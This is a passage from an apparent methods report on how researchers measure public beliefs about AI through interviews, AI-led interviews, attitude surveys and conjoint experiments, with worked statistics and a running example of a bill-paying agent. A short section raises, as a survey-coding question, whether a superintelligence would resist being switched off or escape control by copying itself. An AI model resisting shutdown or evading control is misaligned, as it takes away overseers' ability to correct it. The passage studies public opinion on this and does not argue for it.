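| Share who hold the belief | 10 interviews | 20 interviews | 30 interviews |
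|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 99% | over 99% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% | 96% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 79% |
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 26% |

Twenty interviews are enough to find most of the common beliefs, but they may miss a few of these and will miss most of the rare ones. For example, if ten beliefs are each held independently by 10% of people, the chance that all ten turn up in 20 interviews is only about 27%.

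The formula assumes that everyone who holds a belief voices it. If only half of them do, p is effectively 5% rather than 10%, and the chance of hearing the belief falls from 88% to 64%. Specific prompts make people more likely to voice what they think, but they also suggest ideas people didn't already have, so the interviewer has to balance the risk of missing beliefs against the risk of introducing them.

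Small samples are much worse at measuring how common a belief is. If 4 of 20 interviewees mention something, the best estimate is 20%, but the 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from about 8% to 42%. They also cannot show modest differences between groups. If 8 of 20 experts and 4 of 20 laypeople expressed the same belief, chance could easily explain the gap.

These calculations also assume random selection, which interview studies rarely achieve. If researchers recruit only people with degrees, they may never hear a belief that is common among people without degrees, however many interviews they hold.

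### What interviews have found about AI

For *Reflection of Its Creators* (2024), Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) interviewed 25 members of the public and 20 AI experts. Both groups described AI by comparing it with what they saw as distinctively human, and their ethical concerns centred on AI as something that people make and use. The researchers concluded that the two groups perceived AI similarly but expressed their beliefs slightly differently.

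The public and expert samples were more alike than those labels suggest. Of the 25 members of the public, 20 had a degree and none was over 60. Of the 20 experts, only 6 rated their own knowledge of AI as expert, and one rated it as little. Jensen and colleagues also did not use an influence diagram. Their interview guide starts with what people think of when they hear "AI", then covers its uses, trust, the future and worries, and ends with a request for a definition. It has no direct question about how AI works. The similarity they found is therefore in representations and attitudes, and the two groups could still have very different ideas of how AI works.

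*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) used focus groups to study folk theories of chatbots. The theories covered where a chatbot's knowledge comes from, how the chatbot works, what it is like, and what users can expect from it. People built them by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from trying things out, and comparing chatbots with familiar objects. The theories then shaped how people used chatbots. Focus groups are well suited to finding shared theories because participants explain them to each other. But once one participant offers an analogy, others may repeat it, so their mentions are not independent and the formula above does not apply.

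*Chatbots for News* (2026), by the news and technology research centre CNTI, reports on interviews in the United States and India. Chatbot users generally trusted chatbots, though few knew much about how they work. They lacked words for what a chatbot does and talked about it "thinking" and "reading". According to CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, some people clearly used these words as a shortcut, while for others the words seemed to make misconceptions worse. An interviewer can tell which is happening by asking what the person thinks a chatbot does when it "reads". The automatic scoring of metaphors in *From tools to thieves* could not make this distinction, because it used only the words people had already written.

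In *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search*, Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2025) found that most users' ideas of how an AI search tool worked were too abstract to explain why it gave a particular result. *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025) used 21 interviews to identify four mental models of how chatbots and the services connected to them work together. With a sample of that size, these are probably the common ones, and there may well be others.

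Research on agents shows that people draw on older technology to understand them. Michelle Brachman and colleagues (2025) asked 24 employees of a large technology company to look for information with an agentic chatbot. According to *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025), a summary of the study, 17 described the chatbot in terms of search, and only 9 mentioned concepts such as large language models. Many judged an answer by simple signs such as its length, and they were often confident in wrong answers. Sixteen wanted to know more about the system's logic, but only 11 of those opened the details available. The 15 who did not mention concepts such as language models may still have heard of them but found a search engine a more useful comparison for the task.

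People can succeed at a task despite having a wrong mental model of the agent they are using. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) reports a study in which 31 people thought aloud while using the commercial agents Operator and Manus. Participants generally completed the tasks, which were simple, even though the agents' capabilities did not match what they expected. Ines's wrong mental model likewise doesn't stop her from succeeding until she receives a forged invoice.

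In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) inferred mental models from what people wrote. They asked 16 professionals, all early users of AI, to specify a long project twice, once for a human colleague and once for an AI. Participants gave the colleague a goal and left the route open, like a compass, but gave the AI step-by-step instructions, like railway tracks, because they expected it to follow a request literally and miss its purpose. One participant gave the AI everything in the colleague's version and added daily check-ins, believing an AI would "just steamroll right ahead". Participants also thought an AI could absorb far more background material than a person.

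The colleague's version is a useful baseline because it separates how people write for an AI from how they write instructions in general. Still, the detailed instructions may partly reflect habit. The paper says repeated use has conditioned people to give AI direct commands, and people can keep doing so after they stop believing it is necessary. Participants also did not run their specifications, so the study shows what they expected, not how an agent would have responded.

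Most of these findings come from people unlike Ines. In *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025) found that developers pictured a set of cooperating agents as a "team" with roles such as assistant and reviewer. All 13 worked at Microsoft. The researchers also approached 18 people outside AI developer communities, but only one replied. Technology companies can easily recruit people who build or study agents, but those people's beliefs about agents are a poor guide to a building manager's.

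### Why results are hard to compare

Interviews are one of several ways to elicit a mental model, which Sanchez and colleagues sort into four families in their workshop call. Researchers can ask people questions, in interviews or open text boxes. They can have participants think aloud during a task or do a "teach-back", in which they explain the system as if to someone else. They can ask for structured judgments, such as predictions of what a system will do. Or they can have people make something, such as a drawing, or sort cards into groups. Several of these methods are old. For example, *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) lists think-aloud tasks that researchers used in the early 1980s to study how people understand devices.

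Interviews and prediction tests can give different answers for the same person. In an interview, Ines says that the agent pays only approved firms. In a prediction test, she sees an invoice from a new locksmith and predicts that the agent will pay it, because it paid a new electrician last week. Both answers are sincere, but the interview recorded the theory she can state, and the test recorded what she expects in a particular case, perhaps from memory. A researcher who used only one method would call its result her mental model.

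For this reason the workshop organisers doubt that researchers can readily compare results across studies. The review *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* adds that researchers' choice of method depends more on the kind of system and the habits of their field than on a theory of mental models, especially for explainable AI and self-driving cars. If one field uses prediction tests and another uses interviews, an apparent difference between people's ideas of cars and of chatbots may come from the methods. The review offers nine guidelines for choosing methods more deliberately. At the workshop, planned for 2027, participants will elicit each other's mental models of a coding agent or an image generator with a method of their choice, which should show how much the methods' results differ.

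Some studies combine methods. In *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, people thought aloud while playing a word-guessing game with an AI partner, and a larger group then played online and answered a survey. Players who won more often estimated the AI's abilities more accurately. A good mental model may have helped them win, or winning players may have learned more about their partner. What people do with an agent may also differ from what they say about it, so the methods should be compared directly.

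### When the experts disagree

Researchers can call Ines's approved list a mistake because engineers can test it by sending the agent an invoice with a new account number and seeing whether it pays. No such test exists for a superintelligence, and specialists disagree about whether one would resist being switched off and whether training could reliably give it the goals its developers intended. If an interviewee says that a superintelligence would stop people from turning it off, researchers would code the answer as right or wrong depending on which specialist's diagram they used.

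An official position can serve as the benchmark if the aim is to learn whether an official message got through. The pandemic study used the Norwegian institute's web pages this way. But if researchers used a company's safety page as the expert model for advanced AI, they would be measuring agreement with the company.

A better answer is that an arrow shows only that one factor affects another, not how strongly. Specialists who put the risk of losing control at 1% may agree with those who put it at 50% that the risk depends on whether a system can copy itself to other computers, what people let it control and how quickly they would notice a problem. Researchers can then ask which of these factors lay people consider, without deciding which probability is right. Where specialists disagree about whether a factor matters at all, researchers can mark that arrow as disputed and code only whether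 people mention it. With this approach, researchers can't claim that the public is wrong, but they can still report which factors it overlooks.

It is still unclear who counts as an expert. Jensen and colleagues' sample included people who did not consider themselves experts. The Microsoft developers know multi-agent systems well but also explained them by analogy with human teams, so an expert diagram may contain analogies too. Petridis and colleagues avoided having to define an expert by comparing people's expectations of AI with their expectations of a colleague. This comparison shows how people distinguish the two, but not whether those distinctions are accurate.

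### Interviews led by AI

Twenty interviews take weeks of work and still leave an interval of 8% to 42%. Researchers have therefore begun to use language models as interviewers, which can hold thousands of conversations. *Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025) presents an open-source tool that asks open questions, follows up on the answers and requests concrete examples. Trained sociologists judged its interviews comparable to what an average human expert could do in the same online text chat. When sociologists also graded real interviews by human experts, the AI-led interviews received grades close to theirs. In a study of 466 Americans about what gives life meaning, people wrote 142% more words in AI-led interviews than in ordinary text boxes.

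Longer answers are not necessarily more insightful. Geiecke and Jaravel mention a 2025 experiment by Cuevas and colleagues that compared an adaptive AI interviewer with a version that asked everyone the same follow-up questions. Participants were more satisfied with the adaptive interviewer, but the answers they gave it were no richer on various measures.

For mental models, the most relevant test concerns new US government policies. Geiecke and Jaravel had the AI interviewer ask people to trace, step by step, how a policy would lead to its effects. A separate survey with fixed answers then confirmed that the resulting causal chains were relevant. This is close to the interview-then-questionnaire sequence that Morgan and colleagues proposed, at a much larger scale. Geiecke and Jaravel also report that Chopra and Haaland (2024) used AI-led interviews to ask why people avoid the stock market.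 Many believed that investors must know how to pick good stocks, and what people said in the interviews predicted their choices in a survey eight months later.

The largest study of this kind, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by Claude, the company's AI model. Within a week in December 2025, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Claude also sorted their answers into categories. The most common worry was unreliability (26.7%), followed by jobs and the economy (22.3%). People who first mentioned productivity often went on to talk about time with their families when Claude asked what they hoped productivity would bring. Family time may be their deeper reason for wanting productivity, or they may have mentioned it only because they were asked for a reason.

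The participants already used Claude and were willing to talk to it, and the questions were about their wishes and fears rather than how AI works. Penn State researchers Kelley Cotter, Priya Kumar and Ankolika De object that AI interviewers cannot connect with people as human researchers can, and that the data they produce lack meaning (*IST researchers discuss AI interviewers on The Conversation*, Penn State, 2026). This objection is strongest when a study aims to understand a person's life. A mental models study has the narrower aim of collecting beliefs for a later questionnaire, and a patient interviewer that follows up consistently may be good enough for that.

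An AI interviewer creates a further problem when the subject is AI, because it is an example of what people are being asked about. In Anthropic's study, one person who regretted confiding in Claude instead of a friend addressed the interviewer as "you". Someone being interviewed by a chatbot is likely to have a chatbot in mind when answering questions about AI. People who dislike AI are also less likely to accept the invitation. Randomly assigning people to a human or an AI interviewer would show how much the interviewer affects the kind of AI they have in mind.

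Interviewing more people does not solve the problem of coding either. In April 2026, YouGov held 1,184 AI-led interviews with Americans who had opted in, and 20% raised long-term existential risk. If the sample were random, the 95% confidence interval for that figure would be about 18% to 22%, compared with 8% to 42% for 4 people in 20. But the AI-generated theme included changes in power and the use of AI in weapons as well as loss of human control. YouGov illustrated the theme with a quotation that AI may have a bigger impact on society than the Industrial Revolution, nuclear power and the internet combined, a view that someone enthusiastic about AI could also hold.

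## Standard attitude surveys

Respondents to an attitude survey classify their own views by choosing among answers that the researchers wrote in advance. Pew Research Center (2026), for instance, asks US adults whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% felt both equally. The answers do not show which AI each of the 3,488 respondents had in mind.

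### Finding and weighting respondents

The most careful US polls use a probability panel, a standing group of people whom researchers recruited at random. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) describes the panel used for a July 2026 poll. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, picks households at random from a list that covers about 97% of US households. It invites them by post, email, telephone and home visits, then draws panel members at random for each poll.

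Of the sampled households, 24.9% joined the panel, and 29.7% of the members drawn for this poll completed it. Multiplying the two gives a response rate of 7.4%, so although people are invited at random, most do not answer.

Members of an opt-in panel sign up to take surveys, usually for small payments, rather than being invited at random. *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, surveyed 1,202 adults from several such panels.

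Pollsters of both kinds then weight the answers so that underrepresented groups count for more. Suppose a sample has 600 people under 50 and 400 people aged 50 or over, but the two groups are equal in the population. Each younger person gets a weight of 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 and each older person a weight of 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. If 40% of the younger group and 70% of the older group are worried, the raw figure is 52% and the weighted figure is 55%. In the Maryland survey the weights ranged from 0.13 to 2.36, so some people's answers counted about 18 times as much as others'.

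Weighting corrects only for characteristics the researchers measured. The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) introduced in *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, provides a good test of how much this matters. In late 2024 the researchers gave it to 1,099 US adults whom the polling company Ipsos recruited from commercial panels, and to 1,510 adults on Prolific, the website that supplied the metaphors in *From tools to thieves*. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that the weighted results from the two samples differed significantly on 82% of the questions. For example, 66% of the Ipsos sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 57% of the Prolific sample.

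Prolific users had more experience of AI (64% had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the Ipsos sample), but this did not explain the gaps between the two groups. All the measured differences between them, including age, income, politics and experience, accounted for only about 4% of the gap in moral concern about AI. The researchers treat the Ipsos sample as more accurate. They are probably right, since it also matched the census on education and income, but its members came from commercial panels too, so it is unclear from this comparison which figure is closer to the truth.

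### What the margin of error covers

The margin of error describes how far a random sample is likely to differ from the population by chance. For a share p among n randomly chosen people, the 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The margin of error is widest when p is 50%, and pollsters usually report this maximum. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) presents a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, a US think tank that favours stronger AI regulation. The formula gives a margin of 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,007), or 3.1 points, but the institute reports 4.2.

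Weighting usually accounts for such a difference, because it makes the result depend more on the people with large weights. Pollsters express the loss as an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen people who would give an equally precise estimate. Solving the formula for n gives

n = 0.25 × (1.96 / 0.042)² ≈ 544

The 1,007 interviews therefore provide about as much information as 544 equally weighted ones. For a set of weights w, the effective size is roughly (Σw)² / Σw², which gives 960 for the invented sample of 1,000. The AIMS survey lost little information to weighting because its Ipsos sample already resembled the census. Its 1,099 respondents had an effective size of 1,023.

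A small effective sample matters most when researchers compare groups. The AI Policy Institute calls the party differences in its poll negligible and reports that 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. If each party made up a third of the effective sample, or about 181 people, the margin of error on that five-point difference would be about ±7 points, so the true gap could be zero or as large as 12 points.

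The formula also leaves out errors that are not due to chance. Random sampling alone would rarely have put the two AIMS samples more than about 4 points apart on the sentient-AI ban, but they were 9 points apart. An opt-in panel is not a random sample, so its margin of error describes how much the result would vary if it were one.

### What Americans say about AI

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. YouGov (2026) found that 71% held this view in early May. In September, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% did, while 8% thought AI was moving too slowly. About eight in ten AP-NORC respondents also said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important government priority.

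Most survey questions about more advanced systems come from organisations with a position on them. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between policies for advanced AI, they preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and preferred those standards to a ban on systems more powerful than today's by 66% to 21%. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that nearly three-quarters of adults wanted slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds wanted an immediate pause until developers prove that it is safe. If everyone answered both questions, more than a third must have supported both, although a pause and slow development are different policies. The support for caution looks real, but the figures are weaker evidence of which policy people want.

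An Ipsos survey for Google in autumn 2025 came closer to asking about AI agents. In it, 41% of Americans trusted an AI tool a great deal or a fair amount to give accurate information, but only 25% would trust one to "handle personal tasks". These uses differ roughly as a chatbot differs from Ines's agent, and a general question about trust in AI would not distinguish them.

Opinions of AI also depend on the area it affects. In early 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked 1,330 adults what effect AI would have over ten years. For medical research, 57% expected a positive effect and 16% a negative one. For the US economy, 19% expected a positive effect and 38% a negative one. Averaging such answers into a single attitude towards AI would hide these differences.

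The answer options can also change the headline result. Pew's question has a middle option, and 9% of Americans said they were more excited than concerned. In the AI Policy Institute's poll the same month, 18% of likely voters were more excited and 56% more concerned. Ipsos offered four answers, none neutral, and 33% of Americans were fully or mostly excited while 66% were fully or mostly concerned. The samples and dates also differ, but the gap between 9% and 33% does not show that excitement collapsed.

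Ipsos asked the same question in 21 countries, and 80% of Nigerian respondents leaned towards excitement. The comparison between countries is flawed because Ipsos used a probability panel in the United States but used online panels and river sampling, which recruits people while they browse the web, in the other countries. Nigerians who answer online surveys may well like technology more than other Nigerians do.

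### Beliefs about how AI works

Some surveys measure beliefs about a mechanism, which brings them close to mental model interviews. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the firm Tavern Research gave 2,301 US adults multiple-choice questions about AI. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, reanalysed their data. Most respondents, 86%, knew that chatbots write and answer questions in text. Far fewer knew what happens when a chatbot responds:

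| Answer chosen | Share |
|---|---|
| It looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| It guesses the next words from patterns it learned | 28% |
| It follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| A human in the background writes the answer | 6% |

When asked how AI learns to write, 39% of respondents chose the best answer, that it read huge amounts of text. Another 33% thought programmers had written rules, and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions.

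The employees who described an agentic chatbot in terms of search, in the interviews above, were only 24 people at one company. This survey suggests that the comparison with looking things up is common across the country. But the four shares add up to 100%, so nobody appears as unsure. Random guessing would have given each answer about 25%, so the 28% who chose the right one may include many lucky guesses. But guessing can't explain why 45% chose the database and 6% the hidden human. People who had never considered the matter probably chose whatever resembled a technology they knew.

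Parts of the answer key are also debatable. Many chatbots now search the web before they reply, and developers train models partly on answers that people wrote. A respondent who knew this might have hesitated over the "wrong" options. Mishra argues that people who believe in the database will trust chatbots too much. That is reasonable, but the shares alone don't test it. The researchers would need to compare trust between respondents who chose the database and those who didn't.

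Philipp Brauner and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University compared what lay people and specialists expect AI to do. As Petrova (2026) reports in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, they surveyed 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, mainly from Germany and the Netherlands. Each participant rated a random selection from 71 scenarios, such as AI tutoring students or destroying humanity. For each scenario, they judged how likely it was within ten years, how risky and how beneficial it would be, and how good or bad it would be overall.

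On average, the experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. The experts gave benefits about three times as much weight as risks in their overall judgements, while the public gave risks much more weight than the experts did. The experts' ratings also varied widely across scenarios, while the public rated nearly all of them with similar, moderate concern.

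That last difference may come partly from people who had no view. If informed people would rate one scenario +2 and another −2 on a scale from −3 to +3, but 40% of respondents answer at random, with an average of zero, the group's average ratings shrink to +1.2 and −1.2. The public then seems to distinguish between the scenarios less than its informed members do. Random answers less easily explain why risks counted for more with the public, since they usually weaken such links. The study's data also date from early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, when few Germans had much experience to draw on.

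### Answers made up on the spot

The political scientist Philip Converse drew attention to such answers in 1964. He used interviews that put the same policy questions to the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side both times, when tossing a coin would have put 10 in 20 on the same side. If a share s of people hold a fixed view and the rest toss a coin each time, the share who answer the same way twice is

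s + (1 − s)/2

If 65% of respondents give the same answer to a two-option question in two surveys, and those without a stable opinion answer as if tossing a coin, then 30% have a stable opinion. On a question about the government's role in housing and electric power, Converse found that answers given four years apart were about as similar as answers given two years apart. If people had really been changing their minds, their answers would have differed more over the longer period, so coin tossing was the better explanation. He called these random answers non-attitudes.

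Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that a vague question can make people with real views answer inconsistently. This objection applies especially to AI. A respondent asked how worried she is about AI might think of forged invoices in May and answer "very worried", then think of her helpful chatbot in June and answer "not worried". Converse's model would classify her as answering at random, although she has a stable attitude towards each use of AI. A survey could distinguish her from someone answering at random by asking respondents what they had in mind each time.

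Offering "not sure" gives people without a view a way out. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) did so in February, and 16% took it. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, give AP-NORC's full results, which leave almost no room for such an answer:

| Pace of AI | February, with "not sure" | September, almost no unsure answers |
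|---|---|---|
| Too fast | 63% | 64% |
| About right | 19% | 27% |
| Too slow | 2% | 8% |
| Not sure | 16% | – |

The two questions also differ in date and wording, so the missing option may not explain the whole difference. If it does, people without a view mostly picked "about right" or "too slow", which barely affects the majority for "too fast" but greatly affects the share who want faster AI. Someone comparing the 2% with the 8% might conclude that support for faster development had quadrupled in seven months.

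Researchers can also exclude unsure respondents during analysis, as the AIMS researchers do when they calculate agreement. They report 66% support for a ban on sentient AI, which leaves out everyone who chose "no opinion". If a fifth of respondents had done so, only 53% of the whole sample would have supported the ban. In the same survey, 35% thought sentient AI was possible, 25% thought it was not, and 40% were unsure. It can be rational to support a ban on something that may be impossible, because the ban does no harm if the thing can't exist. Still, many of those supporters can't have had a clear idea of what they wanted to ban.

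### Agreeing by habit

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser showed this in the 1970s by giving two random halves of a US sample opposite statements about the causes of crime. In one half, about 60% agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions, and in the other, about 57% agreed with the reverse.

The AI Policy Institute got its highest figures from agree/disagree questions. Besides the 86% who wanted an off switch, 84% agreed that Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI, and 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. People's tendency to agree with statements probably inflates these numbers a little, but it can't explain most of the agreement, because voters also favored mandatory standards by 78% to 8% when they chose between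 two policies instead of responding to a statement.

Habitual agreement is harder to rule out in comparisons between countries. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed 1,800 people in Germany and 1,756 in the United States about four aims for adjusting AI output (accuracy, safety, reducing bias and promoting ideals). Americans supported all four more strongly. They attribute this to Americans' greater use of AI and openness to technology, but the result would look the same if Americans were simply more willing to say they support things. A few reversed statements, such as one saying developers should leave the output alone, would help separate the two explanations, because habit would raise agreement with those too.

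### Changing the words

Researchers can measure the effect of a word by randomly assigning people different words for the same thing. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, did this for systems that make or support decisions. In their first experiment, 397 participants each read one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "computer program", "robot" or "artificial intelligence", and rated what it referred to. Their second experiment, with 622 participants, repeated a well-known study of trust and fairness but varied the term used in its descriptions of hiring and other management decisions. The term affected how complex people thought the system was and how much they trusted it.

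The first experiment had only about 40 people per term, so the margin of error on the difference between any two terms is about 0.44 standard deviations, and it would often miss smaller effects. None of the ten terms referred to an advanced AI system. "Superintelligence" could plausibly have a larger effect than any of them, or a smaller one if people treat it as a synonym for AI. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should control "Expert-level" and "Superhuman" AI, the same three groups came first for both, and technology companies came fourth. People may want the same oversight for both systems, or they may not have distinguished between them.

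The arguments people read in a survey can affect their answers as much as the names it uses. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues ran an experiment within a national survey and found more support for AI among people who read about it as social progress than among those who read about it as a Pandora's box. Adding pictures made no difference on its own.

Other wording experiments have found very little effect. In April 2023 YouGov gave three groups of Americans different versions of a question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 58% with no arguments, 61% with an argument in favour, and 60% with arguments on both sides. The results may have been so close because all three groups judged the same concrete proposal, whereas the groups in the Bingaman experiment read opposing descriptions of AI itself.

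A large difference between two versions can also be a sensible response to two different questions. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about banning a local data centre, with the ban worded the same way each time. 57% chose the ban when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, and 38% did when the alternative came with mandatory safeguards. Someone who would accept a data centre with safeguards, but would rather have none than one without rules, would choose the ban only in the first case, so the 19-point drop does not prove that opinions on data centres are unstable. Conjoint experiments extend this approach to many features at once.

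Some researchers mix terms for AI on purpose. *Public Opinion and the Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed AIMS answers from 2023 and found that people who saw more risk in AI, or trusted the government more, were more likely to support regulation, while those who trusted AI companies were less likely to. The questions mentioned "robots/AIs", "LLMs" and "chatbots", and Bullock and colleagues argue that this variety makes the research more robust. That is reasonable for a link between trust and support for regulation, because a link that appears across several terms probably doesn't depend on any one of them. The variety is a drawback when someone quotes a single percentage, since an answer about chatbots may not hold for robots.

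What people picture when they answer a question about AI can change even when the wording stays the same. In 2021, Pew introduced its question on excitement and concern by describing computer programs that learn human tasks such as recognising speech or pictures. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) described AI as technology that lets computers do things like create text and images and make decisions. Each description was fair for its time. When a survey gives no description, respondents' own idea of AI may change in the same way, even though the questionnaire stays the same.

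### What repetition and longer scales can fix

Many of these flaws matter less when pollsters compare one year with the next, because they largely cancel out if they stay constant. Suppose 30% of people answer at random every year, and the share of worried people among the rest rises by 10 points. The overall figure then rises by 7 points, which understates the change but gets the direction right.

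Pew's results show how well repeating questions can work. Between December 2022 and summer 2023, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% to 52%, far more than sampling error could produce. It was still 52% in June 2026, but over the last two of those years the share who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States rose from 64% to 71%. A general flaw in how people answer surveys would probably have changed the answers to both questions, so the growing pessimism about jobs is probably real. The Annenberg Public Policy Center also repeats its questions, and its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) prints the results of its two 2026 surveys together so that readers can check for changes themselves.

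Repeating a survey question works less well when what people mean by "AI" changes. The Pew Research Center reports that the share of Americans who are concerned about AI has hardly moved since 2023, while the share who use ChatGPT has more than doubled. The worried half may once have had film robots in mind and may now be thinking of their jobs or their children's homework. A stable percentage can't show whether that has happened.

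For individual respondents, researchers reduce noise by averaging several questions on the same subject. If the answers to any two questions correlate at r, the reliability of an average of k questions, meaning the share of its variation that reflects what they have in common, is

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the questions on a topic have an average correlation of r = 0.3 with each other, a single question has a reliability of 0.30, the average of five has 0.68, and the average of ten has 0.81. The AIMS survey uses such averages to measure perceived threat and moral concern, among other things.

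Averaging doesn't remove a habit of agreeing, because the habit pushes every answer the same way. Researchers therefore word half the statements in the opposite direction. For example, someone with a neutral view (4 on a scale from 1 to 7) whose habit adds one point to every answer gives 5 to both "AI agents threaten people like me" and "AI agents are no threat to people like me". The researchers reverse the second answer from 5 to 3, which brings the average back to 4. But if she was picturing a chatbot throughout, that average is her view of chatbots, mislabelled as her view of AI agents.

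## Conjoint experiments

A survey question about "AI agents" leaves each respondent to decide what an agent is. In a conjoint experiment, researchers describe two agents in a short table of features, and the respondent chooses one. Companies use the method to find out which features sell a product, and political scientists use it to study how people choose between candidates or policies.

### Attributes, levels and pairs

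Researchers call the features that vary "attributes" and their possible values "levels". For Ines's bank, one attribute might be the price, with the levels "free" and "€6 a month". Another might be approval, with the levels "asks before every payment" and "pays bills under €200 without asking". A computer picks a random level of every attribute for each of two agents and shows the agents side by side. The respondent chooses one agent and then sees a new pair. In the studies below, each respondent made 9 to 13 such choices.

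Drawing features at random separates those that usually come together. When Ines took the free agent that pays bills without asking over the €6 agent that asks every time, the bank couldn't tell whether she likes agents to act alone or only wanted to save €6. In a conjoint experiment, agents that ask are free as often as agents that don't, so price can't explain why people choose one kind more often than the other.

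### The average marginal component effect

The usual result of a conjoint experiment is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014). It is the average change in an option's chance of being chosen when one feature changes and the others vary at random. For approval, it is

AMCE = E[ Y(1, p; a′, p′) − Y(0, p; a′, p′) ]

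Y is 1 if the respondent chooses the first agent and 0 if they choose its rival. The 1 or 0 in the brackets shows whether the first agent asks before paying, p is its price, and a′ and p′ are the rival's approval rule and price. E is the average over all respondents and all the prices and rivals that the computer might draw. Because the computer draws the levels at random, researchers can estimate the AMCE by taking the rate at which respondents chose agents that ask before paying and subtracting the rate at which they chose agents that don't.

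Suppose Ines ranks four agents from most to least liked: a free one that asks, a free one that doesn't, a €6 one that asks, and a €6 one that doesn't. She compares each agent with a rival that is equally likely to be any of the four. She chooses her favourite over the other three and tosses a coin when the rival is identical, so she chooses it 3.5 times out of 4 on average.

| Agent | Ines's ranking | Share of pairs it wins |
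|---|---|---|
| Asks, free | 1 | 87.5% |
| Doesn't ask, free | 2 | 62.5% |
| Asks, €6 | 3 | 37.5% |
| Doesn't ask, €6 | 4 | 12.5% |

Agents that ask win 62.5% of the time on average, and agents that don't ask win 37.5%, so the AMCE of asking is +25 percentage points. The same calculation gives +50 points for being free. Ines therefore prefers agents that ask, although the one she took at the bank doesn't. In a real experiment, each person sees only a few pairs, and researchers average the answers of many people.

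The calculation assumes that a choice doesn't depend on the pairs a person has already seen, or on which agent appears first in the table. Researchers can check both assumptions, for example by comparing early choices with late ones.

The AMCE also depends on which agents the researchers show. If the bank tested only free agents, those that ask for approval would win 75% of the time and the others 25%, so the effect of asking would double to 50 points without any change in Ines's preferences. The researchers also choose the attributes, so an experiment on price and approval cannot reveal that Ines cares most about who refunds her after a mistaken payment. Mental model interviews are a good way to find such missing attributes.

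### When most people prefer the opposite

Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, warn that political scientists often read AMCEs as majority preferences. They show that an AMCE can indicate the opposite of what most people prefer, even when every respondent chooses rationally.

Five residents of Ines's building can illustrate this. The bank tests agents that speak against agents that write, and each kind is either free or costs €6. Two residents are nearly blind and would take any speaking agent over any writing one. For them, speech matters more than price, so its effect is +50 points, like the effect of price on Ines. The other three would rather read, but only if the two agents cost the same. For them, the effect of speech is −25 points. The average over the five is

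(2 × 50 − 3 × 25) / 5 = +5 points

The bank could correctly report that speech makes an agent 5 percentage points more likely to be chosen. But it would be wrong to say that residents prefer agents that speak, because three of the five do not.

Bansak and colleagues reply in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* that the AMCE is useful because it gives strong preferences more weight. In an election, it equals the effect of a feature on a candidate's expected share of the vote, whatever the pattern of voters' preferences. In their example, most voters are right-handed and might prefer a right-handed candidate if everything else were equal, but hardly any would vote on that basis. The AMCE of handedness would therefore be close to zero, even though a count of how many voters prefer each option would make handedness look important.

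Both sides agree that the AMCE combines the direction of preferences with their strength, but they disagree about how to use it. The AMCE is the right figure if the bank wants to know how many more customers a speaking agent would attract. To find out whether most people would prefer a speaking agent, as a newspaper might want to, researchers should show people two agents that differ only in speech. Bansak and colleagues add that a conjoint experiment of the usual size collects too little data on each person to estimate the share of people who prefer a feature.

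### Which artificial beings people would not harm

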